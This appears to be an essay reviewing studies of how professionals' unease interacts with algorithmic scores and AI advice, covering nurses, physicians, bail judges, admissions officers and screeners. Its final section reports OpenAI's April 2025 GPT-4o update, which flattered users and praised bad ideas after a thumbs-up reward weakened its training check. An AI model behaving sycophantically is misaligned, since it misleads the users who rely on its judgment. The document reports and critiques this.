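When the AI acted as an adviser, participants whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy rejected more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did somewhat worse overall. So the drift didn't simply make people defer. A nurse who works for months with software that always reports high confidence might become surer of her own judgments, including the judgment that a patient is fine.

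Practice could explain part of the change, because no group worked through all three stages without an AI. The measurements are also averages over 40 questions, so they can't show whether people became less doubtful about the particular cases that deserved doubt, which is the question most relevant to unease.

### When the AI's confidence fits the person's

On the invented ward, perfectly calibrated software could mislead a nurse if, among patients with the same score, those who worried her most were the safest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, deliberately created the same kind of situation in a card game with 703 players. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red. The player then saw an AI's estimate of the probability that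 the card was red and could change the guess.

The AI was equally well calibrated for the three main groups, but the researchers biased which cards two of the groups saw. In the badly aligned group, players saw too few red cards from piles that were redder than the AI's figure and too many from piles that were less red. So among piles with the same AI figure, a player who felt surer of red was more likely to be facing one of the less red piles. The second group saw cards with the opposite bias and the third saw an unbiased sample, and both were much better aligned with the AI.

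When their first guess was the worse bet, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the badly aligned group. That comparison is hard to interpret because the badly aligned players also had misleading evidence of their own. It is cleaner to compare them with a fourth group, who saw cards with the same bias but got AI probabilities that the researchers had adjusted using the recorded confidence of 302 other players. The adjustment made players about 2 percentage points more likely to end with the better guess, whether their first guess had been good or bad. The evidence for that improvement was decisive for good first guesses but weak for bad ones.

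Recorded judgments can improve the number that an AI displays, but in this game the records of 302 people improved it only slightly. The players' evidence was also a handful of cards that they could count, and nobody had to report a feeling they couldn't explain.

### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Professionals making real decisions may be harder to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions season. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

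If the officers had relied heavily on the scores, applicants should have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the estimated chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimate was a decrease of half a percentage point.

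The scores may still have influenced the officers. With a standard error of 0.33 points, the effect could be as large as about 1.1 points. Only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so the higher score could have improved their chances by a quarter. The two scores were also only about two steps apart on average when they differed. A nurse might likewise act the same whether she sees 2% or 3%, but we would learn little from that about how she responds to seeing a score at all.

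The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university used the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Those arrangements may explain the officers' independence as much as their expertise does. The experiment also can't show whether their independence led to better decisions, because admissions has no agreed right answer.

### Doctors given wrong advice

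Medical questions have right answers, so researchers can count how often doctors abandon a correct one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their training. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer to each with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

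The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended strongly on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
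| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Wrong advice with an apparent source led 15 of 23 physicians who had the right answer to change their answer, while wrong advice without one almost never did. An expert who can't explain her unease is in a weak position against a model that appears to have references, even when the references don't establish its claims.

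The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's, so the doubt may have caused part of the pattern. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues avoids that problem. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, Jabbour's team showed clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and adding visual explanations of the AI's output didn't remove the harm.

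Wrong advice can look harmless in a trial if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is 0.2% of all readings, but one in ten of those where the AI was wrong. The 0.2% rate describes how safe the system is over a year of ordinary work, but the one-in-ten rate is more relevant when a pathologist suspects that the AI has a particular case wrong.

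### What teams do when two AIs agree

A hospital may soon have several models assessing the same patient, and their agreement can feel like strong evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems built on models from 2024 and 2025. Teams of up to three people agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then settled on a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

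| Situation | What teams did |
|---|---|
| Both AIs gave the same correct answer | Switched to it 82% of the time |
| The AIs disagreed and one was correct | Switched 45% of the time |
| Both AIs gave the same wrong answer | Abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time |
| The team was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it | Failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time |

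Across all the questions, teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but they did so several times as often when the AIs agreed. Two systems built on the same model, or trained on the same records, can make the same error.

The last row of the table may be the most relevant to unease. People who were wrong became hard to correct once a machine agreed with them. If a surgeon already thinks the patient is fine and then reads the software's estimate of 2%, his opinion has been confirmed before the nurse says anything. Her worry then has to overcome both his opinion and the estimate, although both may be based on exactly the same numbers.

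When a team and an AI gave different answers, using the AI's confidence score to choose between them was about as accurate as tossing a coin. When teams cited a confidence score as the reason for their choice, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 92% when they cited their own knowledge of the subject. People probably cite their own knowledge on questions they find easier, so this comparison somewhat overstates how much that knowledge helps.

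When the two AIs disagreed, players picked the better answer 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time by the end. They learned quickly which systems to trust because they heard the right answer soon after every question, which doesn't happen when a ward pauses because a nurse is worried.

### Whether the combination beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than the person when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI when the AI was. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so on this evidence one might expect human judgment to worsen more decisions than it improves.

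Trials with doctors broadly fit the older pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

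Doctors who always deferred to the AI would have matched it, so too much deference doesn't explain these results. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quotes the abstract of a paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues about an experiment with radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't account for the overlap between the two. Agarwal's team concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

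Fact-checkers made a similar mistake. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, a researcher described showing them an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers were less accurate than the AI alone, even though they could see its estimate. This result is consistent with the arithmetic of unease for people who override a very confident model too often.

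The quiz teams did better. They were right on 43% of the questions before seeing the AIs' answers and 82% afterwards. Someone who always knew which of a team's two AIs to pick would have scored 78%. Gor and colleagues had commissioned questions that would expose different weaknesses in people and machines, which favoured teamwork. The hiring experiment likewise included the personality rating to give people something to add. Both results fit the theory of Amin and colleagues, in which combining a person with an AI helps when the two have different information.

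A hospital therefore can't judge the value of a nurse's unease by whether nurses with software outperform software alone on average. That average combines thousands of routine patients, for whom her interference might make results worse, with the few whose trouble she can see and the software can't. Her unease could be worth having for those few patients even if acting on it lowers overall accuracy.

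### Intuition that people can describe

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, came closest to separating intuition from reasoned disagreement. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with an AI's help, and found three ways in which intuition led people to override the AI. Sometimes people had a strong sense of the right answer, and the AI gave a different one. Sometimes they looked at the AI's explanation and thought it relied on the wrong features of the case. Sometimes they sensed that the AI would handle that kind of case badly.

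The first kind most resembles a nurse's unease about a patient. The second is a criticism that a colleague could check, and the third resembles an expert's sense that a case is unlike any she has seen. If the only question on a form were "Do you disagree with the software?", the answers would not distinguish the three kinds.

The type of explanation affected how well people used their intuition. When the AI showed how much each feature had contributed to its prediction, participants did no better than they had without AI and followed more of its wrong predictions. When it showed two similar past cases, with its prediction and the true answer for each, they followed fewer wrong predictions and did better than either the people or the AI alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues think examples interfered less with how people naturally form impressions, and sometimes alerted them that a prediction was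 unreliable. The numbers come from an exploratory analysis of 26 people, so the finding is tentative but worth testing further.

The study used "intuition" broadly, to include beliefs based on knowledge as well as instinct. Thinking aloud also favours intuitions that people can describe, so the transcripts might not show when someone felt that a prediction was wrong, couldn't say why and went along with the AI. The participants were mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers, and nobody's unease came from years of looking at the same kind of case. None of the experiments with professionals recorded unexplained unease separately from ordinary disagreement.

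### Recording the judgment first

These results suggest that a nurse should record any unease before she sees the software's score. If she reads the score first, nobody can tell afterwards how much of her calm came from the score rather than the patient.

Suppose the useful nurse on the invented ward reads the score first, and a reassuring 2% leads her to dismiss a third of her worries at random. For every 1,000 patients with that score, she now flags about 37 instead of 55, including four instead of six of the 20 who will deteriorate. Her likelihood ratio is still 6, because she has lost true and false alarms in the same proportion, so a hospital that monitored only the ratio would not detect the problem. If she recorded her worry before and after reading the score, the hospital could identify the flags she dropped and check what happened to those patients.

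There is a strong case for measuring an expert's unease by recording it before she sees the AI's answer, which preserves her first judgment. The evidence that this keeps her from abandoning that judgment is much weaker. In the hiring experiment, participants committed to a decision before seeing each recommendation, but the AI's reasoning still reduced the benefit of what they knew. The dermatologists also wrote down their own answers first, and 15 of 23 still gave up a correct one when the AI seemed to have a source.

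The first judgment is also not fully independent of the software. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people stated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's, but their confidence still drifted because of earlier questions. A hospital that wants a baseline unaffected by the software would have to collect nurses' judgments before installing it. The experiment suggests that telling nurses what happened to their patients would limit the drift after installation.

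None of these experiments compared people who recorded a judgment first with people who didn't, so they can't show how much recording one helps. The nearest evidence is a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and others saw it after forming their own. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. But the trial measured diagnoses, and a doctor can reach the right diagnosis more often while losing some of the worries that would have led to a second look.

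A hospital could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning shifts on which nurses are asked about unease either before or after the score appears. If seeing the score first removed a third of their flags, about 2,100 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop from 55 flags per 1,000 patients to 37. The hospital would need about 19,500 patients in each group to detect the drop that matters, from six deteriorating patients flagged per 1,000 to four.

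## Records of experts overruling algorithms at work

Courts, hospitals and public agencies often record what an algorithm recommended, what a professional decided and what happened next. These records cover thousands of real decisions, which experiments rarely do. But they can lack the most important outcome. When a judge jails someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released.

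### Bail judges and a risk formula

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way around this problem for bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. A formula based mainly on age, criminal history and current charges scored these risks and recommended release for about 84% of defendants.

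The judges overrode the formula in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of the people it would have jailed. In slightly over half of the overrides, the judge jailed someone the formula would have released. These cases are the closest match to an expert's unease about a reassuring score, but the study's main results combine both kinds of override.

A judge may override the formula because she thinks jail does too much harm, even if she agrees with its predictions. Suppose it would release 84 of 100 defendants and she releases 90. More of hers will probably get into trouble, but that tells us about her priorities rather than her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the formula at her own release rate, which here means comparing her 90 with the 90 defendants it scores as safest. In symbols, the effect of judge j's discretion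 is

ΔM = M(j) − M(s(j)),

where M(j) is the misconduct rate among the people she released and s(j) is the score cut-off at which the formula would have released the same share.

The second term includes people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined who heard which case, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, the misconduct rate among her low-scoring defendants is a good estimate of the rate for people with similar scores whom stricter judges jailed. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

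In the 2023 working-paper version, Angelova and colleagues estimated that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain than the others (95% interval from about 41% to 97%).

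Of the people the judges released, 15.9% later committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. These figures suggest that the judges did slightly worse than a lottery would have, because the people they jailed were slightly safer than average. The gap is within the margin of error, but the broader finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm held up under many checks. For example, 91% of judges did worse than the formula when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, and 95% did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

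When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But the judges averaged about 600 cases each, which was too few to measure any one judge's performance reliably. Meehl's proposal to score each clinician's exceptions would face the same difficulty, because an expert will usually have far fewer unexplained hunches than a judge has bail decisions.

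### What separated the better judges

Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as stronger if there was less than a 90% chance that she did worse than the formula. Under this loose standard, the stronger group can include judges who probably did worse. Even so, misconduct in that group was 1.5 percentage points lower than the formula's rate, while in the weaker group it was 3.5 points higher.

Neither a judge's years of experience nor how often she overrode the formula predicted which group she was in. Gender, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

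Both groups used the formula's own inputs in almost the same way. The researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions from those inputs, much as Goldberg had built formulas to imitate clinicians. The imitation did better than the weaker judges, as in Goldberg's study, but the stronger judges did better than their imitation. Their advantage therefore probably came from private information, such as details in the written report that the formula ignored. The weaker judges had the same reports but used them differently:

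| Detail outside the formula | Weaker judges, compared with stronger ones | Whether it predicted misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone number | Released fewer of these defendants | Not strongly |
| Address in another state | Released fewer | Not strongly |
| Charge of violence against an adult | Released more | Yes |
| Warning from a pretrial officer, such as a threat to others | Released more | Yes |

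The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a judge heard the case of someone facing a new charge of murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rates hardly changed. Among all the judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not detectably fall.

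A judge who has just heard about a murder may feel that the next defendant is dangerous without realising the feeling came from another case. Asking her whether she has had a bad case recently might expose the mistake.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones were less likely to report giving high weight to demographic factors, especially race, and more likely to report emphasising mental health, addiction and financial resources. With so few judges, these differences are only suggestive. The stronger judges also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

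Some of the stronger judges' success may have come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If those measures prevented misconduct, the benefit would appear in the study's results as skill in choosing whom to release. This matters because an expert who feels uneasy may do more good by changing the plan than by reversing the decision.

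The judges also had little chance to develop the kind of intuition that Kahneman and Klein would trust. They never learned how the people they jailed would have behaved, and when someone they had released faced a new charge, a different judge usually heard the case. They generally decided from the written report before the defendant appeared by video, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. Their record is strong evidence against trusting hunches in a job like that, but much weaker evidence about a nurse who has watched a patient all day. These judges rarely asked defendants questions, so the study can't show whether pausing to ask a few would have helped.

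### Patients whom a formula can't tell apart

An expert can do worse than a formula overall and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. They look for pairs of cases with identical inputs, so that any model using those inputs must treat them alike. Then they swap the expert's decisions within each pair. If her decisions contain no extra information, swapping them should improve her record about as often as it harms it. In symbols, with X for the model's inputs, Ŷ for the expert's decision and Y for the outcome, the test looks for evidence against

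P(Y | Ŷ, X) = P(Y | X).

Consider the invented nurse who is uneasy about 30% of the patients who will deteriorate and 5% of those who won't. Take 1,000 pairs of patients who all have identical readings and a score of 2%. In about 39 pairs, exactly one patient will deteriorate. The nurse's feelings about those pairs will be roughly as follows:

| Her unease before the outcome | Pairs | Effect of swapping her judgments |
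|---|---|---|
| Only about the patient who deteriorates | 11 | Makes her record worse |
| Only about the patient who stays well | 1 | Makes her record better |
| About both or neither | 27 | None |

If the nurse's unease carried no information beyond the pulse and blood pressure that the software already reads, the 12 pairs in the top two rows would tend to split evenly, like 12 coin tosses. A split of 11 to 1 or better in her favour would happen only about three times in a thousand.

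Before rounding, the split is about 8.1 to 1, which is the likelihood ratio of her unease (6) divided by that of her calm (0.74). It is higher than 6 because the split reflects both her worry about the right patients and her calm about the others.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. They compared doctors' decisions about whether to admit each patient with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula with nine inputs. A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days after being sent home. By this standard, 55% of the doctors' decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients and would have caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with 99% for the doctors.

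Yet the doctors clearly used information that the score leaves out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in two. One possible reason is that the score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can learn that by asking, so a hunch isn't needed to explain the result.

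The doctors' extra information may also have been mostly reassuring. They admitted 86% of the patients, including most of those who turned out not to need it, so admission was weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Sending a patient home was much more informative, since only about 3% of the patients sent home had a bad outcome, compared with 42% of all patients. In Riga, too, doctors' feeling that a child would be fine was more informative than their alarm.

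The decision to admit could also have affected the result, because an urgent procedure counted as a bad outcome only if the patient was in hospital. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that readmissions would reveal many of the mistaken discharges. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it.

### When extra information hardly improves the average

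Exact matches are rare when a model has many inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore look for groups of cases that a whole family of models can't usefully separate. They call a group S indistinguishable if, for every model f in the family,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number and the covariance measures how closely the model's output and the outcome rise and fall together within the group. If the expert's decisions have a covariance c with the outcome in that group, a simple formula that uses them has an average squared error at least 4c² lower than any model in the family, give or take 2α.

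The guaranteed gain can be tiny even when the expert is useful. For the invented nurse and patients with a score of 2%, c is 0.0049, which guarantees an improvement of only about 0.0001.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they returned to the bleeding patients and sorted them into seven groups that simple decision trees couldn't split further. The doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes within the groups, but adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 among 724 new patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

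Doctors' judgment seemed most useful in one of the seven groups. If doctors had decided only those cases and a rule had decided the rest, the hospital would have admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need admission, instead of 77%. The share of bad outcomes caught would have fallen from 99.7% to 97.4%, below the 99% that medical guidelines expect. A hospital could use this kind of analysis to decide when to ask for a doctor's opinion.

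Experts can also add something when they have the same data as the models. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms diagnosed a partially or completely collapsed lung in the same 148 images. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer, and the published percentages imply that 42 of the 148 diagnoses were false alarms.

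| Radiologist | False alarms rejected (of 42) | Real cases wrongly rejected (of 106) | Share of rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 53% |

Each radiologist was about two to three times as likely to reject a false alarm as a real case, so their disagreement was informative. But around half their rejections were wrong. Letting radiologist 2 overrule the algorithms would have made the diagnoses less accurate, and letting either of the others do so would have made almost no difference. Their doubts would justify a second reading much more easily than a reversal. A newer model might also learn to spot these false alarms, because the evidence was in the image.

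### Child-welfare screeners who saw the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to study whether the screeners noticed the errors.

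After the county introduced the tool, the screeners' decisions moved closer to its scores. But they followed a score less often when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is good evidence for keeping a person involved in case the software fails. It is weaker evidence for letting unease count against a calibrated model, because the faulty scores were not reliable probabilities. The screeners had also heard the caller's account and could look up a family's history, so some may have seen that the score plainly contradicted the record. And the comparison was with the score the model should have produced, which can itself be wrong about a child.

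### College advisers and homelessness caseworkers

Experts often use private information to choose how to help rather than to make a prediction. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged students at risk. One student told an adviser about a medical condition that made walking long distances impossible, which the software had no record of. The adviser helped the student plan a timetable with classrooms close together.

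The advisers logged 20 kinds of action, such as recommending a timetable or sending a student to career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swapping test to check whether each kind was related to later grades or enrolment among students with similar records. Five kinds were, and they made up 67% of all actions (5,615 of 8,385). The researchers describe these actions only as "potentially expertly targeted".

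An adviser's action can change a student's outcome, but a relationship between the two can have other explanations. For example, students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably already plan to come back. Three of the five actions were associated with worse outcomes, perhaps because advisers had correctly sensed which students were in trouble, or perhaps because the advice didn't help. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on students' records, advisers' actions and outcomes can't settle such questions alone, because different causal explanations can produce identical data. The advisers' notes help because they show that advisers considered money problems and personal circumstances. But advisers can only write down reasons they can state, so the notes are least informative about unease.

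The advisers took part in a randomised trial in which students with intensive advising had higher grades and graduation rates than those with ordinary advising. The result is evidence for the whole programme, including the software, regular reviews and specially trained advisers. The old risk scores were not available, so nobody can check how often the advisers overruled them.

The number of overrides can also be a poor guide to how often experts disagree with an algorithm. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited supply. In their model, a caseworker has k overrides left and τ decisions still to make, and sees how much good an override would do in the present case. She should use one only if that gain is at least

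V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining decisions. The difference is the value of saving the override for later.

Suppose an expert has two decisions left and can overrule the algorithm only once. In half of all cases an override would do no good, and in the other half it would bring an average benefit of 10. Saving the override is worth 5 on average, so she should use it now only for a gain of 5 or more. If a few cases bring enormous benefits, she should be more patient. Doubling the benefit of every override would not change how often she uses one, because the value of waiting would double too.

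Pokharel and colleagues compared this model with records from homelessness services in St Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The "algorithm" was a rule that the researchers inferred from past placements. Caseworkers overrode it in favour of a type of housing more often when places in that housing opened up. Overrides were also more common on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The results don't show whether the overrides helped anyone.

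On a hospital ward, a shortage of monitored beds would distort the record of a nurse's unease. She may ask for a pause only for the patients who worry her most when every monitored bed is full, but act on weaker feelings when beds are free. Her overrides would then look more accurate on busy days even if her judgment was the same.

### Whether human oversight of algorithms works

Many governments rely on human oversight to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology in government, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what they ask. He drew on laboratory experiments on how people rely on algorithms, and on studies of officials who defer to algorithms too much or override them badly. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable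 and shift the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it.

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports much of this argument. It also cites work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for a common heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable medical justification.

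The child-welfare screeners are the best counterexample, because they partly corrected for errors that a fully automated system would have acted on. The emergency doctors and the stronger bail judges also had useful information that a formula lacked. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients. This may be because they know when an exception makes sense, but doctors may also be overconfident about their own families.

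These examples show that oversight can work, but they don't undermine Green's main proposal. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. Such evidence would have shown that discretion in the bail court did harm on average, and it would have supported letting screeners in Allegheny County disagree with the algorithm.

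### What the records leave out

Hardly any of these records include the professional's reason for disagreeing. A judge may jail a defendant because of a pretrial officer's warning, dislike of the formula, racial prejudice or a feeling she can't explain, and all four appear in the data as the same override. Comparing judges at the same release rate removes one policy disagreement, over how many people to release, but it can't separate the other motives.

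The records also leave out unease that nobody acted on. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, judges may expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported. Some judges may have felt uneasy and released the defendant anyway.

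An override record can show how accurate or inaccurate unexplained unease could have been, but not how accurate it was. Suppose two hospitals each record 100 overrides of a reassuring score. At each hospital, 20 of the 100 turn out to be justified, and staff gave no reason for 20 of the 100.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Justified overrides with no stated reason | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
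| Justified overrides with a stated reason | 10 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| All justified overrides | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Unexplained overrides were right half the time at Hospital A and never at Hospital B, but the two hospitals have identical totals. Those totals would fit any number of the 20 unexplained overrides being justified, from none to all. If staff had noted at the time whether they could give a reason, each hospital would know how often its unexplained overrides were right.

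## Incidents in which unease and instruments pointed different ways

Unlike most override records, accident reports often include the reasons for a disagreement, because investigators question the people involved and read what they wrote at the time. In each of the four incidents below, somebody's unease conflicted with test results, a safety record, an alarm or cockpit instruments. Nobody involved had a probability from a model known to be calibrated.

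### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

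OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, described what the company had known beforehand. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions, seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks" said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

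The good results were weak evidence about sycophancy, because none of the pre-launch tests measured it. In training the update, OpenAI had also added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. If people reward flattery, they will do so in both the training data and the test, so the test was partly subject to the same error as the training.

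*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, differs somewhat from OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that the hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team running the vibe check had set up a company messaging channel to discuss sycophancy. The team thought this version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

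If the employees are right, at least some testers could name the problem and just hadn't measured it. A colleague could have checked their objection in an afternoon by asking the model about a few dozen bad business ideas. OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could have paused for a few days to write a proper test. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

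The testers only partly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for valid intuition, which are reliable cues and enough practice with feedback. They see at once how each version replies, and OpenAI describes them as experienced designers who know its written standards for the model well, so they are well placed to notice when a new version behaves differently from the last one. They have had much less practice predicting whether the difference will harm the public. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and when it withholds a version, nobody learns how the public would have reacted.

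In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post responding to OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests overrule the vibe checks. That is a fair judgment of this launch. To judge the testers, we would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and how often they missed a bad one. They may have missed one a month earlier. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not mention any testers objecting to the March version.

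OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT.

Later events give only indirect evidence about how well OpenAI has kept these promises. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer. But in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

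*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o, tested the same developer access point twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. This shows why outside auditors need to know when a model changes. The reversal isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because that promise concerned announcements about ChatGPT itself.

In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records might show whether a tester's unease has stopped a launch since 2025. Outsiders would rarely find out otherwise, because they never see the versions OpenAI holds back.

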